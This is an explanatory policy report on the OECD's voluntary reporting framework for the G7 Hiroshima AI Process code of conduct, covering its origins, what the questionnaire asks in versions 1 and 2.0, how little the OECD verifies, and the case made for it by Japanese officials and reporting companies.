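# The OECD reporting framework for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct

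## How the G7 code of conduct came to have a reporting framework

The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is a questionnaire and public website through which organisations voluntarily describe how they manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based policy forum of mostly wealthy democracies, runs it at the request of the G7. The questions follow a code of conduct that the G7 issued in October 2023, when Japan held the group's rotating presidency. The code is one product of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), the G7's wider work on governing advanced AI, which is named after the city where it began.

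A handful of companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI models. Their home governments can at least legislate or summon executives, but nearly every other government depends on what the companies choose to say about what their models can do, how they tested them and what went wrong. This dependence is the underlying problem, and it affects even G7 members. At the Evian summit in June 2026, the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give countries other than the United States access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). For a government with no such company at home, the main question is whether a common channel with the same questions for every company would reduce this dependence or only collect what the companies had already put on their own websites.

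A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployer, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot, uses or offers AI systems built on other organisations' models. The OECD (2026) splits this group into application developers and deployers proper. Frontier developers already publish two kinds of safety document on their own initiative. A system card comes out with a model and gives its test results, limits and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when a model has them. Anthropic publishes both. Its entry in the 2026 action plan of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), a voluntary grouping of countries that support the process, cites its system cards and its safety framework, the Responsible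 Scaling Policy. Red teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm, for instance by coaxing it into explaining how to make a weapon.

### Japan's presidency and the code

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and told their ministers to work on the governance of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Economic Diplomacy*, dates the launch of the Hiroshima AI Process to that instruction.

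Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, represented a Hiroshima constituency and pledged to take the lead on global rules for generative AI together with like-minded countries (Nordot, 2024). He also described disinformation as part of the technology's "dark side". David Boling, an analyst at the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the dark side of AI* that Japan wanted to influence how other countries regulate AI, and that the process was a rather incremental way to do so. The European Union was finishing a binding AI law in 2023, while Japan and the United States preferred voluntary commitments, so an incremental text was about the only kind they could all endorse.

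On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders welcomed two documents from this work in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). The first is a short set of guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The second is the code of conduct, which restates the principles as 11 actions and adds detail on each. In December the ministers combined both documents with a set of principles for all AI actors, an OECD report on generative AI and some joint projects. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe the combination in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* as the first policy package on AI that the G7's democratic leaders had agreed on.

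### The 11 actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long and voluntary. The G7 meant organisations to follow it while governments work out more lasting rules. The code's actions fall into five groups.

| Group | Actions | What organisations should do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and reducing risk | 1, 2 | Test for risks and reduce them throughout development and use; after release, look out for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse |
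| Informing others | 3, 4, 5 | Report capabilities, limits and suitable uses publicly; share information on risks and incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society; disclose policies on governance and risk management |
| Security and provenance | 6, 7 | Protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from outsiders and insiders; help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks |
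| Research and public benefit | 8, 9 | Give priority to research on safety and to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education |
| Standards and data | 10, 11 | Help develop and adopt international technical standards; manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property |

Action 1 bears most directly on frontier models, and it is surprisingly specific for a diplomatic text of 2023. Developers should use red teaming and other tests, both internal and independent, at several points before and after release. The risks they should look for include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes bias, privacy violations, disinformation, and events that set off a chain reaction affecting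 up to an entire city.

Action 3 matters more to an outside government. Organisations should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, with details of the safety evaluations, the results of red teaming and the limits on appropriate use. Such a report is roughly a system card. A ministry would know a good deal about the models if it promptly received a complete report for each one.

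But the code gives companies considerable discretion. It mostly uses the verb "should", often qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Action 4, for example, calls for developers to share information with public authorities "as appropriate" and in a way that safeguards intellectual property. The code also included no way to check whether the companies that endorsed it were following it. The G7 promised only to develop proposals for monitoring tools, in consultation with the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental body for joint AI projects) and others.

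### Italy's presidency and the pilot

Italy inherited the promise when it took over the presidency in 2024. A work plan that the G7 ministers adopted in December 2023 had already put a monitoring proposal on that year's agenda. The ministers met in Trento on 15 March 2024 and made the task more definite in *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, an annex to their declaration. They undertook to find, develop and introduce tools for monitoring how organisations that voluntarily commit to the code apply it. Their aims were accountability and an understanding of the code's "impact and effectiveness". The second aim is much harder to meet because it requires knowing what companies would have done without the code, which a company's description of its current practice cannot show.

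The OECD suited the task partly because it was already close to the work. The code builds on the OECD's AI Principles of 2019, which the OECD (2024) describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the OECD had supplied the report on generative AI that went into the Hiroshima package. All seven G7 countries are members, along with many others, so the OECD could extend the framework beyond the G7 without a new institution. The OECD also has no power to inspect or fine an AI company. That was probably an attraction for a voluntary scheme, since firms risked little by answering, but it also meant that nobody could compel them to give better answers.

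Italy turned the promise into a working instrument within the year. It chaired the G7 working group that oversaw the drafting of a set of questions on the 11 actions, with support from the OECD and advice from businesses, academics, civil society and research institutes. The leaders backed the plan at their Apulia summit in June, according to the chronology in *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD then tested the questions with volunteers.

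Twenty organisations from ten countries took part in this pilot. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) lists the countries as Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Italy, which held the G7 presidency at the time, is not on the list, and neither is France. The participants ranged from developers of advanced systems and global technology companies to start-ups, universities and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing. Official accounts give 6 September 2024 as the pilot's closing date but differ on its start date, which is 9 July in the overview and 19 July in the G7 ministers' joint statement (2024).

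The G7 members saw the results on 18 September. According to the overview, the OECD would next compare its questions with other reporting schemes to avoid duplication, look for ways to shorten the text, build an online form that adapts to the user, and propose a brand by which the public could recognise participating organisations. Most of these steps would make reporting easier or reward organisations for doing it, and few of them would help an official use the answers to judge a model's risks. The designers' focus on the reporting organisations at this stage was perhaps unavoidable, because the scheme depends on volunteers.

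The ministers discussed the findings at Cernobbio on 15 October and asked for a finished framework by the end of the year. The OECD published its report on the pilot on 23 December (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued report on the pilot phase*), and on 26 December the Japanese ministry announced that the G7 had settled the final version of the framework.

### From the launch to version 2.0

The OECD and the French government launched the framework at an event in Paris on 7 February 2025, according to the invitation, OECD's *Launch of the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025). The OECD (2025) named thirteen companies that had pledged to report, all from two of the seven G7 countries: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce from the United States, and Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank from Japan. The first reports were due by 15 April.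 After that, organisations could submit at any time, and the OECD invited them to update their reports every year.

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. Twelve of the thirteen companies that had promised to report did so; Amazon is missing from the list that accompanies the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The other seven reporters included the model developer AI21 Labs, the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The school answered the same questionnaire as OpenAI, about a code for developers of the most advanced AI systems.

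Canada's G7 presidency in 2025 left the framework unchanged. In December, eight months after the first reports were published, the G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the reports easier for users to understand, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group.

France widened the framework's intended membership during its G7 presidency. The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a second pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) described the revision as an extension beyond large model developers to the wider range of firms that develop and deploy AI, particularly small and medium-sized enterprises. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, including the French model developer Mistral AI and the Paris transport operator RATP. The change fits the rest of the French programme,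 which prioritised AI adoption by smaller firms. In their declaration of 29 May, the G7 ministers praised the revised framework and promised talks on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. The wider membership may well help a small company looking for a trustworthy supplier, but it does little for a government worried about the next frontier model unless the frontier developers' own answers also improve.

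That worry was back on the agenda within months, when the G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026. The French chair issued a statement on the security of frontier models, including their misuse for cyberattacks and possible loss of control. The chair called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, suggested a dedicated high-level group as one option, and listed the reporting framework among the existing efforts that governments could use. In *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) sees an advantage for Japan in relying on existing work, because a new international body would have meant a fresh contest over design and leadership, whereas this approach lets Japan contribute a process that it started.

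### The Friends Group

Japan also sought supporters outside the G7 from early on. Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in a speech at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting in Paris, which Japan chaired that year. The Government of Japan's *Co-creation of the Flow of Change* (2024) includes the text of the speech. He announced the group on 2 May 2024, with 49 countries and regions as initial members, according to *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Kenya, Nigeria, Brunei, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined later that year.

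Membership in the Friends Group is voluntary and means support for the spirit of the process. The group had 57 countries and one region in October 2025, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. It had 66 countries and regions in March 2026. The ministry's August 2026 list, which 春夏冬 cites, has 69 countries plus the European Union. Companies and international organisations can join a parallel Partners' Community, which started with 16 members in February 2025 and had 52 by October 2026.

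Most Friends Group countries have no frontier developer, so their governments are the obvious readers of the reports, though membership figures don't show how many officials read them. The action plan that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group adopted in Tokyo on 16 March 2026 includes some practical work toward building that readership. The OECD, Japan's communications ministry and Thailand's foreign ministry are to lead workshops on the OECD's AI principles and the reporting framework, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority is to help compare the code with the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Much of the rest of the plan concerns training, AI skills and examples of AI in use.

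## What the framework asks and what the OECD checks

A government official who wants to rely on a report needs to know what the company had to disclose and whether anyone checked it.

### How an organisation submits a report

An organisation can report only if it has a base in an OECD member country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or another country that adheres to the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the formal text of the OECD's AI Principles. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, counts 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations this rule excludes. There is no minimum size or technical level. The current invitation, in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, covers developers, deployers and providers of advanced AI systems.

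On the original portal, an employee opened an account with a name, job title and work email address, which the OECD used to authenticate the answers. Colleagues can share a Word copy of the questionnaire, but the OECD accepts only the online form. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, completing the questionnaire takes about three to four hours, depending on how easily the organisation can find the information and coordinate internally. That is enough time to collect existing policies but far too little to run a new safety test, so the OECD evidently expects companies to describe work they have already done.

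Version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* ends with a box that the organisation ticks to confirm that, to the best of its knowledge, the information is "accurate and truthful at the time of submission". A company does not breach this attestation if it changes its practices a month later, or if its policy team didn't know what the engineers were doing. The Word copy of version 2.0 has no such box, although the FAQ on the OECD's new site still lists the attestation as a requirement.

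The OECD then publishes the report in full under the organisation's name. Organisations that commit to the code of conduct and complete the questionnaire are also listed under the "HAIP brand", a display of names, logos and reports on the OECD's AI website. The OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement of an organisation's practices or systems nor a certification that it complies with the code. In effect, organisations qualify by reporting, whatever the report contains, so a company that admitted to doing no red teaming would get the same listing as one with a large testing programme.

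Organisations must report again at least every 12 months, and the OECD can remove them from the brand page if they do not. So far it seems to have applied this rule leniently. Japan's communications ministry (総務省) counted 25 participants as of 1 May 2026 in its guide for organisations preparing a report, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). According to the dates on the OECD's list, 19 of them had last reported more than a year earlier. The OECD was about to replace the questionnaire, so it made sense for them to wait. But nine of the 25 had still not renewed by the end of November 2026, when all 25 were due to have reported again. The OECD still listed their old reports, perhaps as an archive.

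Even when it arrives on time, a yearly report is better suited to describing a company's policies than its models. A frontier developer may release several models between reports, and the rules do not require it to update its answers when it does. The OECD can ask for a complementary submission between reporting periods, but its FAQ does not specify what would prompt this. Bogen and colleagues suggest tying updates to events instead, such as a serious incident or a large jump in capability. That would serve an outside government much better, because last year's answers are least reliable after such events.

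### What the Secretariat verifies

The OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, handle the submissions. In the FAQ for the original site, the OECD promised that the Secretariat would check that each submitting organisation is in an eligible country and has answered all the questions, and that supporting materials such as links are accessible. The OECD also said there that the Secretariat would not assess the substance of the submissions.

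These checks catch very little. "Not applicable" apparently counts as an answer, since Bogen and colleagues found that several first-round organisations gave it for multiple questions. A working link may not support the claim beside it, and the company can change the linked page after the check. The OECD does not undertake to verify whether the red teaming described in a report took place, how thorough it was or what it found.

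It is unclear whether the OECD still makes all these checks before a report appears. The FAQ was still on the version 2.0 site in June 2026, with the same promises. By the end of November, the page listing the reports had a new disclaimer, in which the OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" their content before publication. The March disclaimer had no such sentence. The FAQ and the new disclaimer are compatible if staff check links and completeness after publication, and eligibility is arguably not a matter of content. Still, a report may go online before anyone at the OECD has read it.

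The OECD may delist an organisation if it finds out that the organisation acted out of line with its report or gave information that it did not believe to be accurate. But the Secretariat does not look for such cases, so someone outside, such as a journalist, a former employee or a regulator, would have to discover them. The FAQ contains no procedure for complaints. All 25 first-round reports were still on the OECD's list in November 2026, so there is no visible case of delisting. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI risk disclosure by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified", which matches the OECD's own account of what it does.

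The OECD's light checking is understandable, because verifying claims about model testing would require technical staff, access to the models and the consent of companies that take part voluntarily. Even so, a government should give a statement in a report only slightly more weight than the same statement on the company's own website. The attestation justifies the small difference because it makes a knowing falsehood more embarrassing.

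### Confidential material

In March 2026, the rule was that organisations "should not include confidential or proprietary data" in their reports. The OECD has since changed "should not" to "must not" and extended the ban to personal and "otherwise sensitive information". Each organisation also confirms that it has all the internal authorisations it needs, and it alone is responsible for anything it discloses, even by accident.

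The ban on sensitive or proprietary information follows from the decision to publish everything without redaction, and it sensibly keeps companies from posting unfixed security flaws on a public website. But it also excludes much of what governments would most like to know. Detailed results from testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons are sensitive, the abilities of a model still in development are proprietary, and an account of a near miss may be both. The stricter wording also gives a company's lawyers a good reason to cut any sentence they are unsure about.

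On paper, the OECD has a way around this, because it reserves the right to request "additional non-public supporting information". The FAQ does not specify what the OECD would do with this information, who could see it, or whether the OECD could share it with governments. The first omission is puzzling because the Secretariat does not assess substance. There is no public sign that the OECD has ever made such a request, though a confidential request might leave no public trace. A ministry outside the OECD would benefit only if the OECD had a way to pass on what it learned, and the OECD has not published one.

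### The 39 questions of version 1

Version 1 has seven sections, and version 2.0 keeps all of them. The table below gives the number of questions in each section and how many of the version 1 questions begin with "Does", "Is" or "Are", and so first ask whether a practice exists.

| Section | Version 1 questions | Of these, "Does", "Is" or "Are" | Version 2.0 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | 4 | 6 |
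| 2. Managing risks and information security | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 4. Governance and incidents | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5. Authenticating and tracing AI content | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6. Safety research and investment | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 39 | 18 | 31 |

The first four sections matter most to a government concerned about frontier models. In section 1, the framework asks "how your organization conducts testing (e.g., red-teaming)" before a model or system moves beyond development (question 1c). Section 2 covers security, including how the organisation protects its most valuable secrets, "for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights" (2g). Question 3a is whether the organisation publishes reports about the capabilities, limitations and proper uses of its systems. Question 4f ends with "Does your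 organization share and report incident-related information publicly?"

An answer could state that a practice exists, describe it, or report a result. Eighteen of the 39 questions first ask whether a practice exists. Eleven of those also ask for more, such as examples or how the organisation does it. A company could truthfully answer the other seven with a single word. One of the seven asks whether the organisation provides information about the sources of its training data "as appropriate". It does not ask what the sources are, and it leaves the company to decide what is appropriate. Bogen and colleagues write that the OECD wanted fuller answers than yes or no, but that this kind of wording led to some of the thin responses.

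The remaining 21 questions begin with words such as "How", "What" or "Describe", and call for a description. All eight questions in section 2 do this, which makes it the most demanding part of the questionnaire. In section 3, four of the five questions instead start by asking whether something exists. That is unfortunate for outside governments, because section 3 covers what companies tell the public about their models.

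The OECD does not ask for a result in any of the 39 questions, though several come close. Question 1e covers whether the organisation uses quantitative or qualitative measures of risk, and with what caveats, but not what the measures showed. Question 2b covers how testing informs the response to risks. Question 3b covers how the organisation shares the outcome of its risk evaluations with others, but not the outcome itself.

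Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications interprets the questions the same way in its guide. For question 1c, the guide suggests that organisations list their test methods, such as red teaming, stress tests and bias checks, and state whether staff or outsiders carry them out. For 1e, it suggests naming measures such as bias scores, false-positive rates and the number of vulnerabilities. For 2b, an organisation might explain that test results led to new guardrails or a revised incident procedure. The guide does not suggest a score or a failure rate for any of these answers. Japan's government started the Hiroshima process, so the ministry is unlikely to have misread what the G7 wanted.

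Four kinds of information would be especially useful to a government that has no frontier developer and wants to prepare for what is coming, and version 1 requests none of them:

- **Capability measurements.** The closest is question 3a, and it concerns what the organisation has published elsewhere.
- **Training compute**, the amount of calculation that went into a model and a common rough guide to how capable it is. The questionnaire does not mention it.
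- **Unreleased models.** They appear once, in question 2g, as property to protect from theft.
- **Forecasts.** Questions 1b and 2h mention "emerging risks", but only to ask how the organisation identifies and addresses them. They leave out which risks it expects and when.

Question 3a is the only one that lists the contents of a good safety report, including evaluation results, red-teaming results, and a model's capacities and significant limitations. But the question is "Which of the following information is included in your organization's publicly available documentation", so a company can answer completely by confirming that its system cards contain all of it. That answer is of some use to an official who does not know where to look, but it adds no information about the models.

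Companies were free to volunteer more. Version 1 set no page limit and left most answers open, so a developer could have included its test results. The design also has a fair defence, since the framework covers organisations while system cards cover models. Bogen and colleagues describe it as a bird's-eye view of how an institution develops and deploys AI, which a reader would struggle to piece together from documents about single models. For example, a test score would not show who in the company can halt a release. But version 1 did not make this purpose clear, and some of the people filling it in wondered whether to write about specific models or company-wide policy, according to the interviews in the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*.

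### What changed in version 2.0

The most visible change in version 2.0 is the tick-boxes. It has 31 numbered questions and more than 40 lettered follow-ups, so it is shorter mainly because much of it can be answered with a click instead of a paragraph. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that combining boxes with free text lets readers see how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. The OECD will analyse the reports it receives by 15 January 2027.

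Question 2 of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has boxes for 17 ways to identify and evaluate risks, including internal red teaming, red teaming by independent third parties, and public benchmarks. An official can now find out in minutes which companies claim to use outside testers. With version 1, the official had to read every report and guess what it meant when a company didn't mention them. But a tick doesn't show how much testing a company did. A company can tick the box for internal red teaming whether two employees spent an afternoon trying to trick a chatbot or a specialist team worked on one model for months.

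The boxes also vary greatly in how much they require of a company, so counting ticks would treat unequal measures as equal. For example, one list of safeguards for lawful training data includes both hiring an intellectual property lawyer and controls against using websites that engage in large-scale piracy.

Some follow-ups are a clear improvement. Seventeen of the 31 questions still begin with "Does", "Do" or "Are", but each now leads to a request for details, examples or links. Organisations answered yes or no in version 1 on whether they used incident reports to identify risks, but version 2.0 requires them to explain how they use those reports to update risk assessments and trigger corrective action. The best addition is probably question 2.A, on the decision to deploy a model or system. It covers who has the authority to decide, what evidence they need, who must sign off, and which safeguards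 have to be in place first. A good answer would give a government important information about a frontier developer that it could not get from benchmark scores.

Each question now has a label for the roles it suits: model developers, application developers or deployers. The labels are only recommendations. Twenty-one of the 31 questions are for all three roles, and eight are for both kinds of developer. One, on telling users that they are dealing with AI, is for application developers and deployers. Only one is for model developers alone, and it covers how they provide information on the sources of their training data. So the labels spare a small deployer some irrelevant questions, but they do not give OpenAI or Google more demanding ones.

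Version 1 did not include AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence and can use tools. In question 14 the OECD now asks whether the organisation develops or deploys them. Those that do can tick the controls they apply: limits on what an agent may do, human oversight, monitoring, and logs of its actions. They can also tick "Not currently implemented", one of the few options that let an organisation report a gap. Other questions have boxes for the risks of several agents interacting and for emergency controls that interrupt an agent mid-task.

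Question 2 also covers whether any national AI safety or security institute, a government body that tests advanced models, takes part in a company's risk evaluations. If a company answered yes, other governments would know that some state had looked more closely, and they could approach that state directly. The form has no questions about which institute took part, which model it examined or what it concluded.

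Version 1 addressed severe risks only in a phrase in its first question, which asked how the organisation defines and classifies types of risk, "such as unreasonable risks". Version 2.0 has a separate question, 1A, on the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable unless the organisation reduces it. A frontier developer's answer should summarise its safety framework. Organisations may also give examples of contexts in which their systems could "pose unreasonable or intolerable risk". This optional request is the closest either version comes to asking a company what might go wrong with its own products.

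Thresholds appear again in question 15A, the successor to 3a. The table compares the wording of the two.

| Content of public documents | Version 1, question 3a | Version 2.0, question 15A |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | "details and results of the evaluations conducted" | "Summary of results from evaluations" |
| Red teaming | "results of red-teaming or other testing" | "Summary of results from red-teaming and other testing" |
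| Capabilities and limits | "capacities of a model/system and significant limitations in performance" | Capabilities and limits, with "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use or indicative thresholds associated with systemic risks" |

The new question is easier to answer and in some ways less demanding. "Details and results" has become a "summary of results", so a company that publishes a few reassuring paragraphs can tick the box. Because the last row uses "or", a company that only explains what its chatbot is suitable for ticks the same box as one that publishes the capability level at which it would stop a release, and the tick doesn't show which kind of information a company published. The question also covers documentation "for any of your AI products", so thorough documentation of one old model would justify every tick, even if the company released its newest and most capable model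 with none.

However, any organisation that ticks a box in 15A must provide links or references to the information. This helps an official with little time and makes a false tick easy to expose. It also confirms that the question is meant to locate existing documents, not to add to them.

Saeri and colleagues consider version 2.0 better than its predecessor but see a large gap in it. The OECD does not ask organisations which AI risks they face, or which safeguard is meant to deal with which risk. A company could therefore describe its whole process for managing risk without naming a single risk. The optional examples in 1A weaken this criticism only slightly, because a company with something awkward to report is the most likely to skip them. Requiring companies to link risks to safeguards would be a fairly light burden, because they would not have to reveal test scores or secrets. Outsiders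 could then at least see which of the listed risks had no safeguard.

In version 2.0, the OECD still doesn't ask for capability measurements, training compute or forecasts, and the one mention of unreleased models is gone. Apart from the organisation's size and how often it updates its documents, the only figures the OECD asks for are the staff time and annual expense of compliance, and those are optional too.

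## The case for the framework made by the OECD, Japan and reporting companies

Supporters of the framework argue that answering the questionnaire improves how companies govern AI, and that publishing the answers builds trust. They rarely defend the framework as a source of test results. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to Japan's communications ministry who played a leading role in the Hiroshima process, set out the reasoning in Tokyo in November 2025. According to the University of Tokyo's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026), he said that voluntary reports give users, markets and policymakers access to safety information, and that the aim is a virtuous cycle in which trust turns into business value.

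Salesforce, an American business software company that reported in the first round, states in the OECD's *Building a responsible AI future* that its corporate customers require responsible development before they adopt AI. This offers some support for the commercial half of the argument. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't show that customers read these particular reports.

### What reporting companies said in Tokyo

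The fullest evidence for the supporters' case comes from *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), for which three Japanese academics interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations in April and May 2025. Seven of the companies were Japanese (KDDI, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, NEC, NTT, Fujitsu and Rakuten) and four were American (Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google). The interviews were held online and lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most interviewees had drafted their company's answers, and all spoke anonymously and as individuals, not as official representatives.

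On 3 June, the researchers presented their findings at a meeting at the University of Tokyo. Most of the interviewees came, along with academics, members of Japan's AI Safety Institute, and officials from the communications ministry and the Cabinet Office. Iida gave the opening remarks.

All the interviewees worked for companies that had chosen to take part, so the study can't show what deterred other companies. The researchers also requested interviews with the other eight organisations, including Anthropic, through their contact forms, but none took place. For a few companies, the only interviewee was from the Japanese branch and may have known little about how headquarters tests its models.

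Ema and colleagues found that companies were writing for five different audiences.

| Audience | Examples | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies | The OECD, G7 partners | Visibility, and recognition for following international norms |
| Policymakers | Ministries, regulators, parliaments | Trust, and influence on regulation |
| Business and technical partners | Corporate customers, outside developers | Clear contracts and clear responsibility for risks |
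| The general public | Consumers, shareholders, students looking for jobs | Trust and a better brand |
| The company's own staff | Employees in different departments | A shared understanding of how the company governs AI |

The study does not give the number of companies for each audience. The first reports were so uneven partly because companies wrote for different audiences, and a procurement manager and a student need very different documents. Ema and colleagues suggest that each company state its intended audience at the top of its report.

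Companies that write for policymakers also hope to shape policy. Miho Naganuma of NEC was open about this at the November event. She expected discussions within the Hiroshima process to line up with future Japanese policy, and NEC wanted industry's views to count from the design stage. That is not improper, but an official should expect such a company to describe itself as favourably as it can.

Many interviewees said that writing the report had been useful inside the company, even when the report was for outsiders. They had to gather answers from several departments, which made people share information and agree on who was responsible for what. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has adopted this argument, and its *Reporting Framework* describes the framework as a mechanism for "internal capacity-building and coordination" as well as a transparency tool.

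Naohiro Furukawa of ABEJA, a Japanese AI company that joined later in 2025, gave the best concrete example. He had been solely responsible for the company's AI governance since 2020. At the November event, he said that some of the questions were hard to answer and that working through them made him notice things he had overlooked. Questions from outsiders should be especially useful to someone who has run a programme alone for five years.

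KDDI, a telecoms company, instead gave the questions to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources within seconds. Staff then checked the drafts, and an executive approved the report. KDDI's representative Koichi Takagi describes this process in Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi's *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a guide for companies preparing a report. Takagi still credits the exercise with helping KDDI review its progress objectively. That benefit may have come from checking the drafts, since staff can't have learned much about their own company by having a model write them.

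The interviews show the same split. Some companies mainly rearranged what they had already published, while others had to collect new information and write new documents. Several Japanese companies found it hard to coordinate the departments involved. The internal benefit is therefore probably largest for companies that had written little down, and smallest for frontier developers that already have a safety framework and staff to maintain it. Ema and colleagues give no example of a safeguard that a company added because of the questionnaire. If reporting improves safeguards, foreign governments gain too, but only indirectly, and it is a benefit they cannot observe.

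### Comparison without ranking

Comparability would help governments more directly. OECD's *G7 reporting framework* lists "transparency and comparability of risk mitigation measures" among the framework's purposes. In OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce calls the framework a "common language" that lets regulators and companies compare compliance processes across the industry.

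This argument has some merit. Saeri and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, credit the framework with the first structured reports on corporate AI risk management. Version 2.0 has also made some comparisons quick. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) reports, for example, that 8 of the 26 organisations with AI agents assess the tools, data and connected systems around a model as well as the model itself. An official drafting guidance on agents could use that figure. It would be much less useful for comparing two frontier developers, because they may describe the same practice but carry it out very differently.

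The first-round reports were hard to compare. One company's report ran to about 10 pages and another's to about 60, according to Ema and colleagues, and words such as "safety" and "quality" meant different things in different reports. The researchers proposed a shared glossary. Some interviewees wanted a word or page limit, and one participant argued that the framework needed some consistency to stay credible. Others valued the loose wording, because a broad idea of "advanced AI systems" could include companies that use small or openly available models.

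The June meeting showed the limits of the companies' enthusiasm. Some participants objected strongly when the researchers presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking of the reports. In slides shown at the OECD a week later, Ema and colleagues summarised the preference as "keep HAIP voluntary and non-evaluative".

The researchers largely agree with the companies. They fear that crude scores would discourage companies from volunteering to report. They also cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, and expect that companies seeking a high score would write their reports to suit the scorer. A single scale, they argue, would also ignore differences between industries and business models. They would treat a report as a public good, give companies credit for submitting one, and leave audits to separate schemes.

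The worry about scores is reasonable, because a ranking of unverified reports would mostly reward good writing and would penalize companies that admit to gaps. But it is awkward to promote the framework as a way to compare companies and then ask readers not to judge between them. Governments compare companies to make judgments, such as which supplier to trust with a hospital's data or which developer to question first. Ema and colleagues accept that someone should verify the disclosures, and they want any evaluation to consider each company's circumstances. They do not say who would do this work for a small ministry.

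Saeri and colleagues suggest a more practical way to compare reports. Besides linking safeguards to risks, companies could report against an existing catalogue of controls, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has 72 subcategories of practices. Readers could then compare entries across companies and years without an overall score. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the world's 100 largest companies publicly reported at least one measure against AI risks, but rarely linked it to a specific risk.

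### Learning from other companies' reports

The OECD also hopes that companies will copy one another's good practice. Jerry Sheehan, its director for science, technology and innovation, said in an OECD press release in September 2025 that common reference points can help spread best practices. The OECD has since connected version 2.0 to its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Organisations can cite the tools they use there and add new ones. Salesforce expects public reports to inspire "a race to the top".

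Companies have some reason to share good safeguards with their competitors, because a scandal caused by one company's chatbot may well hurt the others too. Muneki Nemoto of NTT, the Japanese telecoms group, said in November 2025 that NTT sees AI risk management as a field for cooperation rather than competition.

Some interviewees in the Tokyo study had read other companies' reports, and they told Ema and colleagues that the level of detail varied widely. The worksheet that accompanies the researchers' handbook offers model answers informed by earlier submissions. This makes it easier for newcomers to take part, but it spreads wording at least as readily as practice, so later reports could come to resemble earlier ones without the companies testing their systems any better than before.

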